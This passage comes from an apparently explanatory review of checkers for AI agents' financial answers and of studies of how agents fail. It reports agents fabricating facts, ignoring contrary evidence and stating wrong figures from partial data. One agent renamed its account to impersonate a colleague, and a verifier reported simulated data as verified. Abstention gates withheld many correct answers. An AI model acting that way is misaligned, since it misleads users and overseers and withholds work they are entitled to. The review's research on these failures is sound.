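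Other evidence supports the low share of arithmetic errors. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) examines a competition in which programs checked company filings for inconsistent numbers. The organisers counted "calculation errors" separately, but some of the cases required no calculation. For instance, if a filing mistakenly gave a cost as −$1,284, the program only had to change the sign. One of the two joint winners failed 15 cases, 14 of which required no calculation. Twelve of the 15 were labelled "calculation errors", so at least 11 of those 12 involved no arithmetic.

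### What an exact quote can't prove

The quote check stops the language model from inventing evidence, but it can't detect when the model takes a number from a genuine quote and labels it wrongly. Suppose the evidence contains the line "Total revenue: 540 (2025), 480 (2024)", in millions of dollars. If the model quotes this line and records 480 as revenue for 2025, the code keeps it because the quote is real and contains the number. Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often wrong labels affected the later checks.

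Such errors may be common, at least with small models. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on company filings and found 944 answers that were confident but wrong. The scale or unit was wrong in 57% of them, and the figure came from the wrong period or column in another 30%. A quote check can't detect either kind of error, because the quote is genuine and contains the digits in the answer.

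### The missing inventory

The accounting and definition checks can find some errors that the quote check misses, because they calculate the answer independently. They can use Z3, a program that tests whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true at once. If v is the agent's answer, f the authoritative formula and x₁ to xₙ its inputs, the conditions are:

x₁ = filed₁, …, xₙ = filedₙ

v̂ = f(x₁, …, xₙ)

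|v̂ − v| ≤ τ

The first line sets each input to the value in the company's filing. The second calculates the expected answer, v̂. The third requires the agent's answer to be within a small tolerance, τ, of the expected one.

In one example, the question asks for Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025, and the agent's answer is $8,946 million. The language model finds four numbers in the excerpt that add up to this answer:

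3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

All four numbers in the agent's sum appear in the excerpt, share the same period and unit, and add up to the stated answer, so the source, timing, comparability and calculation checks all pass. But Texas Instruments' filing includes a machine-readable list of the items that make up each total, and the list for current assets has five: cash, short-term investments, customer receivables, inventory and prepaid expenses. The agent's sum leaves out inventory, which is $4,804 million.

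3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 4,804 + 2,102 = 13,750

The two answers differ by $4,804 million, which exceeds the tolerance of $1.375 million (0.01% of the larger figure). Z3 also checks the agent's answer multiplied and divided by 100, in case one figure is a percentage and the other a ratio, but neither gives a match. The conditions can't all be true, so FinVerify rejects the answer.

Finding the company's own list of items is the useful step here. Once the code has that list, one subtraction reveals the error, and the difference of 4,804 identifies the missing item. Z3 can also report which conditions conflict, but here it lists all seven (the five inputs, the formula and the answer). Guan and colleagues used direct recalculation instead of Z3 when they scored FinVerify on this test set.

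### Results on five test sets

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge on five sets of answers. The first has 357 agent runs by five models on the kind of questions an analyst might ask. Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning* gives the example of a question about how significant AT&T's retirement benefit obligations are in terms of interest, and what this indicates about how the company manages long-term liabilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers in the other four sets. The FinQA and TAT-QA questions come with a table and some text. The FinanceBench questions come from SEC filings. In XBRLFiling, the model had to supply subtotals that Hall and colleagues removed from financial statements.

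In each pair of figures below, FinVerify's comes first and the judge's second. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

| Test set | Answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions | Precision | Precision if every answer is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 357 | 21 / 120 | 65 / 12 | 67 / 1 | 76.7% / 56.4% | 46.8% |
| FinQA | 600 | 49 / 26 | 46 / 333 | 83 / 24 | 89.0% / 85.2% | 83.9% |
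| TAT-QA | 600 | 43 / 15 | 13 / 338 | 39 / 5 | 92.1% / 93.1% | 90.9% |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 4 / 10 | 6 / 22 | 17 / 0 | 87.9% / 69.7% | 67.2% |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 1 / 4 | 17 / 247 | 4 / 3 | 99.8% / 98.4% | 83.9% |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. That ratio understates how often it accepts wrong answers, because most of the answers were correct. The set had only 96 wrong numerical answers, of which FinVerify rejected 94, accepted one and abstained on one. With so few cases, the true rate of accepting wrong answers could be as high as about 6%.

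Some of the four answers it accepted on FinanceBench that were counted as wrong may be correct. One, for example, was 20.0, and the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion". The judge accepted the same four answers.

### The trade on agent runs

Of the five sets, the agent runs are the closest to real work. FinVerify accepted far fewer wrong answers than the judge, but also far fewer correct ones.

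| | FinVerify | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 69 | 155 |
| Correct answers rejected | 65 | 12 |
| Correct answers without a verdict | 33 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 21 | 120 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 135 | 69 |
| Wrong answers without a verdict | 34 | 1 |

FinVerify accepted fewer wrong answers than the judge (11% compared with 63%), but also fewer correct ones (41% compared with 93%). A third of the answers FinVerify rejected were correct, and almost a quarter of those it accepted were wrong, so its acceptance doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

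If a person reviews every answer that the checker doesn't accept, they will have 267 answers to review with FinVerify and 82 with the judge. Of the 185 extra answers, 99 are wrong answers that the judge would have accepted. At the $300 per review used in earlier examples, the extra reviews would cost $55,500, or about $560 for each additional wrong answer caught, provided the reviewer recognised all of them. If the reviewer recognised only 63%, as Panko's inspectors did, the cost would rise to about $890 each. That is cheap for figures that go into a valuation, but expensive for a casual question.

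If nobody reviews the answers and the company discards those the checker doesn't accept, FinVerify would leave it with 69 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, while the judge would leave it with 155 correct and 120 wrong. FinVerify would be the better choice unless the benefit of a correct answer was noticeably greater than the harm of a wrong one.

Guan and colleagues derived the five groups of checks from the incorrect runs in this same set, so FinVerify may do less well on new runs. They didn't analyse the 65 false rejections in detail or test how much each group of checks contributed.

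### Why the comparison favours FinVerify

FinVerify and the language model judge had different evidence. On the agent runs, FinVerify could read tables from the underlying annual reports, but the judge had only the agent's own record of its work. On FinanceBench and XBRLFiling, FinVerify could look up the full filings, while the judge had only excerpts. Without the correct table, a judge can't easily detect that the agent used the wrong one. The results therefore don't show whether FinVerify's method is better than a language model's judgment, or whether access to the filings would have helped the judge just as much. Testing a judge with the same documents and tools would help distinguish these possibilities.

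The judge was also a weak baseline. It was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it was given no examples. On XBRLFiling, it rejected almost half of the correct answers (247 of 501).

XBRLFiling also suits FinVerify because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the sums that companies include in their filings, and FinVerify checks the answers against the same sums. The high score shows that code can find and apply the right sum. It is weaker evidence about questions that don't have one, such as whether AT&T manages its liabilities well.

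### Why results weaken without tagged filings

On FinQA and TAT-QA, FinVerify had only the text and table, so it had no independent record of what each number meant. It rejected 4 of the 54 wrong numerical answers in TAT-QA and accepted 43. Accepting every answer would have given a precision of 90.9%, and FinVerify raised this only to 92.1% while losing 40 correct answers.

When FinVerify made a decision, it was also correct less often than a system that accepted every numerical answer (90.0% against 90.9% on TAT-QA, and 81.6% against 83.9% on FinQA). Most of the answers were right to begin with, so FinVerify's false rejections lowered accuracy more than its correct rejections raised it. The judge did far worse, at about 40% on both sets.

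The other sets with SEC filings differ because companies file most of the figures in their financial statements in XBRL, which tags each one with its concept, entity, period and unit. The tags also help models read filings. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes a study of 5,000 annual reports in which AI's error rate was 9.2% with XBRL, 15.8% with web pages and 18.2% with plain text. Scale errors almost disappeared with XBRL because it stores amounts in full dollars, so the model doesn't have to find a note saying "in millions".

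However, no XBRL tag records the rules that determine group totals in Form 13F tables, even though those tables have a structured format. Some other tables are easy enough without tags. In NumTrace, agents did about as well on executives' deferred pay, which is mostly untagged, as on tagged financial statements. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents plain text in both cases and didn't test whether seeing the tags would have helped.

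### VeriFin: no wrong answers accepted

FinVerify's calculation checks follow VeriFin, which Hall and colleagues published three months earlier. VeriFin uses XBRL figures as inputs and takes its formula from the question, the filing or a registry of standard definitions, without relying on the answer it is checking. If the filing gives Apple's research spending as $34,550 million and its selling and administrative costs as $27,601 million, VeriFin adds them to get operating expenses of $62,151 million and compares the answer with that total.

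In 18 tests, covering six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong. In some tests it accepted only ten answers, so the true precision there could be as low as 69%. False acceptances should still be rare, because a wrong answer gets through only if VeriFin's own calculation gives nearly the same wrong result. If VeriFin chooses the wrong year, however, it rejects a correct answer, as Hall and colleagues found when it checked a correct fiscal 2025 answer against fiscal 2026 figures.

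These false rejections become a bigger problem as the models improve. GPT-5.5 got 597 of the 600 XBRLFiling answers right. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers but also 37 correct ones, so only 3 of its 40 rejections were justified. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, VeriFin rejected 50 correct answers but also more than 450 wrong ones.

The FinVerify and VeriFin papers both report results for the same 600 Haiku answers on XBRLFiling, although Guan and colleagues didn't compare the two directly. FinVerify accepted 484 of the 501 correct answers and VeriFin accepted 455. FinVerify also accepted one wrong answer, while VeriFin accepted none.

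### FinGround: rewriting claims that lack support

VeriFin and FinVerify check single answers, but many agents write paragraphs with several claims. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into claims and sorts them into six types, such as numerical claims, comparisons and calculated figures. For a calculated figure, it chooses one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs in the tables and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. It then rewrites unsupported claims with a citation to a paragraph or table cell.

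Small errors are harder for FinGround to find. It detected only 71% of wrong values within 5% of the correct one, and an error of that size can matter a great deal in a valuation. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts reported 27 errors it had missed. More than half were calculated figures whose inputs weren't in the passages FinGround had retrieved.

Rewriting can also introduce errors, as it did in 4.1% of the rewritten claims that Guo and colleagues checked. Across three test sets, FinGround reduced the share of unsupported claims by 78% compared with GPT-4o working step by step. But the two answered about the same share of questions correctly, 71.2% for FinGround and 71.9% for GPT-4o. FinGround's main benefit was that readers could see where the numbers came from.

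### AuditFlow: how much the agents add

*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks the filings themselves. The test uses 1,000 figures from real filings that an XBRL rule checker had already flagged as inconsistent. Two agents search the filing and the accounting rules, and a third sends them back to look further if they disagree. Ordinary code does the calculations. The system scores a point only if it gives both the figure in the filing and the figure that the rules imply.

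AuditFlow got 87.7% of the cases right with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while its code got 86.7% without any language model. Wang, Ai and their co-authors tried six models. Two, including Sonnet, did slightly better than the code alone, one tied with it, and three made the results worse. Removing the code's checks had a much larger effect. On a sample of 300 cases, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Sonnet and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

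Agents were more useful when the code's rules were incomplete. With a limited version of one rule, letting Sonnet report violations that the code had missed raised accuracy by 15 points. Letting Qwen3.6-27B do the same lowered it by 9 points, so whether an agent should be able to override the code depends on the model. In the related competition, Beskorovainyi used a rule-based program with no language model. It handled 680 cases in 1.4 seconds and got 95.3% right, compared with 97.8% for the winners.

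All 1,000 of AuditFlow's cases contained a known violation, so the results don't show how often it would flag a correct filing.

These violations also show that a filing can't always settle whether a figure is right. Suppose a company reports total assets of $100 million but lists current assets of $60 million and other assets of $45 million, which add up to $105 million. An agent that answers $100 million has copied the filing correctly and used the right concept, company and year. A checker that looks up the total will accept the answer, while one that adds up the parts will reject it. Neither checker can determine from the filing alone which of the three numbers is wrong.

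## Withholding a number when the question does not support one: VerifiQuant

A user's question can contain errors, just as a filing can. One finance question gives a stock's price as $150 at the start of a week and $165 at the end, a gain of 10%. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) changed the first price to $2.50, and two systems that answer by writing and running a program reported a gain of 6,500%. The arithmetic is right (162.5 / 2.5 = 65), but the price is almost certainly a typing mistake, and a careful analyst would have asked about it. Code will also run if the model has assumed a missing input, picked an unsuitable formula or guessed at an unclear convention.

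FinVerify abstains only after an agent has answered. VerifiQuant decides whether a question supports a number before it calculates one.

### Contracts and gates

VerifiQuant stores each formula in a file that Ko and colleagues call a contract. It contains:

- the conditions under which the formula does and doesn't apply
- the inputs, with their types and units
- Python code for the calculation
- limits on the inputs, and known ambiguities, such as whether payments fall at the start or the end of a period.

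VerifiQuant calls an ambiguity hard if it changes the calculation and soft if it only changes how to read the result. A question must pass five gates before the code runs.

| Gate | Test | Who decides | If the question fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does any contract apply? | Code finds up to four candidates and a model judges them | Refuse |
| Intent | Which quantity does the user want? | The same model call | Ask which one |
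| Inputs | Is every required input present? | Code, using values a model extracted | Ask for the missing input |
| Boundaries | Are the inputs within the contract's limits? | Code, using the same values | Name the failed limit |
| Ambiguity | Does the question leave a listed convention open? | A model | Ask if hard, continue with a warning if soft |
| Computation | None | Code | Not applicable |

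The model therefore chooses a contract, extracts the inputs and judges whether a convention is still open, but it never does the calculation. The question "is this project worth it?" should fail the intent gate, because several measures could answer it. When VerifiQuant stops, it records the gate, the reason and what the user needs to supply.

### A loan rate of 6

One contract covers loans and takes the principal, the annual interest rate and the term in years. For example, if the loan is $200,000 over 30 years at 6% and the rate is entered as 0.06, the monthly payment is $1,199.

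The model that extracts the inputs is supposed to convert 6% to 0.06. If it passed on 6 instead, the code would treat the rate as 600% and return about $100,000 a month. The contract rejects any rate of 1 or more, so the boundary gate stops the calculation.

The limit doesn't help with smaller numbers. A user who types "0.5" could mean 0.5%, for a payment of $598, or 50%, for a payment of $8,333. Both readings are within the limit, and the ambiguity gate works only if the model detects that the question allows both.

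Suppose the loan agreement also mentions an 8% penalty rate, and the model extracts that rate instead. The payment comes out at $1,468, 22% too high. The rate is present, below 1 and clearly a percentage, so it passes every gate. VerifiQuant checks whether a value is acceptable, but not whether it came from the right place in the text, so it can still make the binding errors that NumTrace measured.

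### Two ways to count wrong numbers

For ordinary questions, Ko and colleagues measure the silent-wrong rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong number:

Silent-wrong rate = wrong numbers given / all questions = coverage − accuracy

VerifiQuant answered 210 of 250 ordinary questions, a coverage of 84.0%, and got 203 right. Its accuracy was 81.2%, since accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly and a withheld answer lowers it. The other seven answers were wrong, which gives a silent-wrong rate of 2.8% of all questions. Of the answers it gave, 96.7% were right (203 / 210).

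For defective questions, the measure is the false numeric acceptance rate:

False numeric acceptance rate = defective questions answered with a number / all defective questions

If a question's only defect is a soft ambiguity, a number with the appropriate warning doesn't count as a false acceptance. Calculating the false acceptance rate doesn't require correct answers, because an unqualified number is always the wrong response to a defective question.

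### What the gates cost on ordinary questions

The 250 ordinary questions come from *FinanceReasoning*, which provides Python code for the formula behind each one. Every system used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. Two of the four baselines received the formulas from the same four contracts that VerifiQuant retrieved. One of those two also had a prompt listing the kinds of checks that VerifiQuant's gates perform.

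| System | Accuracy | Silent-wrong rate | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates in words | 77.6% | 18.0% | 81.2% |
| Model writes a program | 91.2% | 7.2% | 92.7% |
| Program, with retrieved formulas | 96.8% | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Program, with formulas and checklist | 92.0% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| VerifiQuant | 81.2% | 2.8% | 96.7% |

VerifiQuant was less accurate than all three program-writing baselines, and it gave about as many wrong numbers as the baseline that retrieved formulas but had no checks. Most of its advantage over a model that calculates in words comes from running code. In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues ran VerifiQuant without gates and then with all of them. Wrong answers fell from 14 to 11, but correct answers fell from 225 to 205. The gates withheld about seven correct answers for every wrong one, and someone then has to spend time on each false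 alarm.

### Eighty defective questions

Ko and colleagues made 80 defective questions by changing ordinary ones in one of four ways, with 20 questions for each. They removed a required input, inserted a value that breaks a contract's limit, deleted the words that settled a convention, or replaced the request with one outside the system's scope. They couldn't make reliable test questions for the intent gate, so its value is unknown.

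They built two more versions of the checklist system to find out which part of VerifiQuant's design matters. The first splits the single prompt into five stages, one for each category of check and one for writing the program. The second also shows the model the text of the relevant part of the contract at each stage. Neither runs the contract's code. The table gives false numeric acceptance rates, with coverage of the ordinary questions in the last column.

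| System | Missing input | Broken limit | Open convention | Out of scope | All 80 | Ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas only | 10% | 90% | 95% | 0% | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Formulas and checklist | 0% | 30% | 80% | 0% | 27.5% | 92.9% |
| Checklist in five stages | 0% | 20% | 43% | 0% | 15.8% | 67.1% |
| Five stages with contract text | 0% | 0% | 35% | 0% | 8.8% | 74.8% |
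| VerifiQuant | 10% | 8% | 22% | 2% | 10.4% | 84.0% |

VerifiQuant's rate of 10.4% is 17.1 points below the single checklist prompt's, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 27 points. Open conventions account for 14.6 of those points. The prompt alone was enough to catch missing inputs. VerifiQuant appears to do worse on them only because two cases were mislabelled as false acceptances. The contract has a default of 100 shares for the missing input, and VerifiQuant used it correctly.

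Sadowski and Chudziak found a similar split in their tax cases. When a required figure was missing, the four most accurate models they tested almost never gave the answer to the original, complete case. When the case contained contradictory facts, they gave that answer 63% to 76% of the time. Models apparently detect missing input much more easily than input that can be read two ways.

Splitting the checklist into stages lowered false acceptance by 11.7 points, and adding the contract's text lowered it by another 7.1. Running the contract's checks as code made no measurable difference. So the improvement comes from having the model consider one kind of problem at a time and giving it the specific limits and conventions.

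Running the contract's own code did raise coverage on ordinary questions, from 74.8% to 84.0%. Without it, about 16 of the model's programs failed in each run, which caused most of the difference. A stronger model would probably write fewer broken programs, so this advantage may shrink. The gap in false acceptance narrowed with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the rates were 22.1% for the checklist prompt and 10.4% for VerifiQuant.

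### How many questions have to be defective

The two sets of results together show when the extra gates are worth having. Compared with the checklist prompt, VerifiQuant's rate of wrong numbers was 1.9 points higher on ordinary questions and 17.1 points lower on defective ones. If q is the share of questions that are defective, VerifiQuant gives fewer wrong numbers overall only when:

17.1 × q > 1.9 × (1 − q)

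VerifiQuant gives fewer wrong numbers than the checklist prompt when more than 10% of questions are defective. If 200 of 1,000 questions are defective, VerifiQuant gives 43 wrong numbers and the checklist prompt gives 62, but VerifiQuant also gives 86 fewer correct answers. If only 50 are defective, VerifiQuant gives 32 wrong numbers and the checklist prompt gives 22.

The 10% figure is a rough estimate based on seven wrong answers by VerifiQuant, three of which carried a warning, and about two by the checklist system. It also depends on the four kinds of defect being equally common. If most defective questions lack an input, the gates add almost nothing to a good prompt.

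### Withholding an answer when samples disagree

A simpler way to decide when to abstain is to ask the model the same question several times and give a number only if the answers agree. Ko and colleagues tried this with five answers per question. At 84.0% coverage, this method was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 96.7% for VerifiQuant at the same coverage.

All five samples agreed on 210 of the 250 questions, but their shared answer was wrong on 16 of those. The threshold couldn't be made stricter because the rule already required unanimity. The comparison is also uneven because the agreement rule had no access to the contracts. The program-writing baseline with retrieved formulas answered 99.2% of the questions and was right 97.6% of the time, which beats both abstention methods.

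Agreement between runs is more useful when a model's mistakes vary from one run to the next. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four agents repeatedly on questions that require facts from several passages. When GPT-5 answered only if three runs agreed, it answered 55% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%. The same rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about one point, to 73.4%. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took much the same steps each time and was still usually wrong.

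Using different models helps with some kinds of questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models agreed on an answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on very hard science questions.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers may be less informative when the model uses reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on. The model made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were harder to detect by sampling several answers and comparing them.

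Samples can also agree because they all answer the same defective question. The checklist system reported a 6,500% gain for the stock in all three of its runs, so an agreement rule would have accepted that figure.

Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that a rule that only withholds answers can't add correct ones, whatever signal it uses. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), answering only the finance questions that passed a detector of unanswerable questions raised accuracy from 57.6% to 85.9% but reduced coverage to 23.7%. Out of 1,199 questions, wrong answers fell from 509 to about 40, and correct answers fell from 690 to about 244. The detector wrongly flagged 53% of the answerable questions as unanswerable.

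### Asking for what is missing

Asking the user can recover some of those lost answers if the system asks for the right thing. VerifiQuant responded appropriately to 75.4% of the defective questions, for example by requesting the specific missing input, compared with 55.8% for the checklist prompt.

Models can also decline for the wrong reason. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed an essential premise from finance exam questions and made "none of the above" the correct choice. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B chose it for 89% of the English questions, but correctly identified the missing premise in only 21%.

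Ko and colleagues tested whether the systems could answer correctly after asking for missing information. They used 26 defective questions where asking was the right response, and a script supplied the missing fact if the system had named it. VerifiQuant then answered 73% of these questions correctly, and the checklist system answered 69%. Neither gave a wrong number after the script's reply, so the two did about equally well once they had asked.

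Most current agents seldom ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, and only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked one in more than 5% of information tasks. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out.

### Adjusting a result without rewriting the code

The answer to a clarifying question may require a different calculation from the one in the contract. A model could introduce new mistakes if it rewrote the code, so VerifiQuant's bounded repair step allows only a short arithmetic adjustment to the result. The contract also contains an equation that the old and new results must satisfy, and code tests this equation on five sample sets of inputs.

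Suppose the contract outputs a monthly return, m, and the user wants an annual one. The adjustment is (1 + m)^12 − 1, which turns 1% a month into 12.7% a year. If the exponent were mistakenly 11, the result would be 11.6%, the equation would fail, and VerifiQuant would reject the adjustment.

To test this step, Ko and colleagues damaged the 179 adjustments in the library, for example by swapping an operator or a variable. The verifier rejected 859 (97.7%) of the 879 damaged versions that differed mathematically from the originals. But 358 of the 879 contained a forbidden function call or were too long, which code can detect without testing any numbers. The verifier rejected 96.2% of the other 521.

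Most of the 20 patches that got through were adjustments with an "if" condition that none of the five sample inputs triggered. The test doesn't measure how well the step handles mistakes that models make naturally. In this library, the same model call writes both the adjustment and the equation used to test it, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong in the same way, and the patch would pass.

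### Outside the library

The results on the 250 ordinary questions and the 80 defective ones all depend on a library that matches those questions. A language model wrote each contract from the formula, text and worked solution of one of the 250 test questions, without seeing the final answer, so the library always contained the right formula. In 86 of the 250 contracts, the model copied a number from the question or its solution, usually as an example. The defective questions came from the same contracts, and the researchers confirmed that each value meant to break a limit triggered the contract's own check.

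Ko and colleagues also tested VerifiQuant with a smaller library of 50 formulas, which lacked the formula for 199 of the questions. VerifiQuant withheld an answer on 88.9% of these and answered 7.0% correctly. The baseline that wrote its own programs answered 95.0% correctly, because the model already knew most of the formulas. The silent-wrong rate was 4.0% for VerifiQuant and 4.5% for the baseline, so withholding most answers lowered the rate by only 0.5 percentage points.

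For a more natural test, GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions without seeing the contracts, and a model-assisted revision changed 18 of them. Five people with finance training then decided how a system should respond to each question, and judged that 46 needed something other than a number. VerifiQuant gave a number for four of these, the checklist prompt for six, and the baseline with formulas alone for 26. The difference between four and six could easily be chance. Two-thirds of VerifiQuant's correct refusals occurred because it found no suitable contract, not because it detected the defect.

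The panel judged the other 34 questions answerable, but VerifiQuant answered only seven. It stopped at the scope gate on 24. For 17 of those, including simple ratios and differences, the library had no suitable contract. For the remaining seven, the library had one, usually for a percentage change, but the search failed to find it. The checklist prompt answered 22 of the 34, all correctly.

A larger library would cover more questions but also contain more formulas that look alike. When Ko and colleagues expanded theirs from 25 formulas to 188, the silent-wrong rate on questions the library didn't cover rose from 2.2% to 4.8%, partly because the model more often chose a similar but unsuitable contract.

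VerifiQuant also can't check, while running, whether a contract is right. Before a contract enters the library, automatic tests check that its code runs and returns the right type of result, but a wrong formula can pass them. One contract treats a unit count as optional and sets it to zero by default, although the question the contract was built from can't be answered without that count.

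## Whether agents notice and correct a failed step: a study of 95 failed runs

VerifiQuant can stop before it calculates anything, but many errors arise only partway through a task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from the first error to the final failure. The tasks were mainly web research and question answering, not finance, and a language model annotated the runs. Experiments in which researchers deliberately break an agent's tools cover some of what these runs leave out.

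### Tracing an error through a run

In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task, and one often assigns work to the others. For each failed run, Claude read the whole trajectory and recorded where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, whether it was detected, how the system responded and how the run ended.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a run from outside their sample. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. The renaming was the original error. Two later observations showed what had gone wrong, but the agent did not react to either.

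People had already marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs. Claude placed the error earlier than they did in 37 runs, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the later step acted on. It placed the error later in 11 runs, the only annotations that Wang and colleagues report checking by hand.

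### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In those 88 runs, the first error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, or at step 9 of a 50-step task. The failure typically came after another 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common first errors were a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%) and a made-up fact or result (26%).

| Of 95 failed runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Contained contrary evidence before the failure | 68 (72%) |
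| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 (31%) |
| The system responded, for example by replanning | 34 |
| The response removed the error | 0 |

In 60 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence (88%), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of these runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents replanned, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

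*TRACE* (2026) gives an accounts-payable example of the same thing. An agent processes a $45,000 invoice under written instructions that require a procurement review only for invoices of $50,000 or more. The company has since lowered the limit to $25,000. According to the supplier's record, procurement must review its invoices, and the purchase order lists procurement's approval as pending. The agent retrieves both records, notes that the supplier is approved and the amounts match, and moves on.

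Some of the 95 runs also ended before the agents could correct anything. In 55% of the runs by Magentic-One, one of the six systems, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A financial harness that did this would report an answer with no sign that the run had crashed.

### Repairs that a sample of failures leaves out

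A sample of failed runs can't show how often recovery succeeds. Suppose agents make a serious error in 400 runs, repair it in 300 and fail in the other 100. They recover 75% of the time, but a researcher who collects only the failures will find no successful repairs. Sampling only failed runs therefore nearly guarantees the zero in the table, since a run whose error had been repaired would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

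Agents seem to have corrected some mistakes even in these failed runs. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the fatal error later than people had, the agent made a real mistake at the step people had marked but corrected it, and a different error then caused the failure.

The 72% should also be compared with the share of successful runs that contain some contrary evidence. If most do, a checker that stopped at every contradiction would raise many false alarms.

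### Why rollback can repeat the mistake

Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover from it in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again. In the remaining four, it judged that the error had already spread to state that the agents shared.

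If the agent in the invoice example had misread $45,000 as $4,500, rollback could have helped, because a second reading might be right. But if the agent goes back to the start with the same outdated instructions, it will approve the invoice again, so someone has to replace the instructions first.

These are judgments about what would have happened, and nobody reran the agents to test them. A model may write a different plan on a second try, so rollback might work somewhat more often than in 35 of the 95 runs.

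*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), a small study of one financial research agent, also found most faults outside the model. It sorted 20 failed runs by who would have to fix the problem. Thirteen needed a change to the agent's policy, which in a bank would be the compliance department's job. Four were attributed to the model, three to a tool and none to the data.

### Loud and quiet failures

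A tool failure is loud if the tool returns an error, and quiet if it returns something plausible but wrong or incomplete. *I-PTC* (2026) includes a loud failure in a payments app, where the first request for a user's transaction history returns an error and the next one works. The failure would be quiet if the first request returned only half of the transactions and reported success.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared loud and quiet failures by placing software between six models and their tools. In each faulty trial, the software either returned one error, such as a timeout, or altered one result while keeping its format, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60%. Some of the 24 tasks involved a trading interface.

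Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so the 58.8% overstates how well they recognised wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

Kraishan also measured recovery by comparing the final state of the environment in runs with a fault to the state the same model reached without one. Because models vary between runs, even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The match rate was 39.9% when a tool had disappeared and 60.4% when a value was wrong.

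The second figure doesn't take into account what the agent told the user. If an agent reads a false account balance and reports it to the user, the account doesn't change, so the trial can count as a recovery.

### Wrong answers from partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the agents' answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and ran 2,100 trials with nine types of fault. The share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Results for four of the faults show how much the type of fault matters.

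| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported a problem or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The true rate for partial data is probably above 38.3%, because the fault had nothing to remove or alter in about a quarter of the trials where it occurred.

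Kaynar and colleagues then kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave a wrong answer 35.2% of the time when the tool returned misleading partial data, and 16.0% of the time when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) also points to diagnosis as the main obstacle. Most agents that had failed a task succeeded after getting a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tool.

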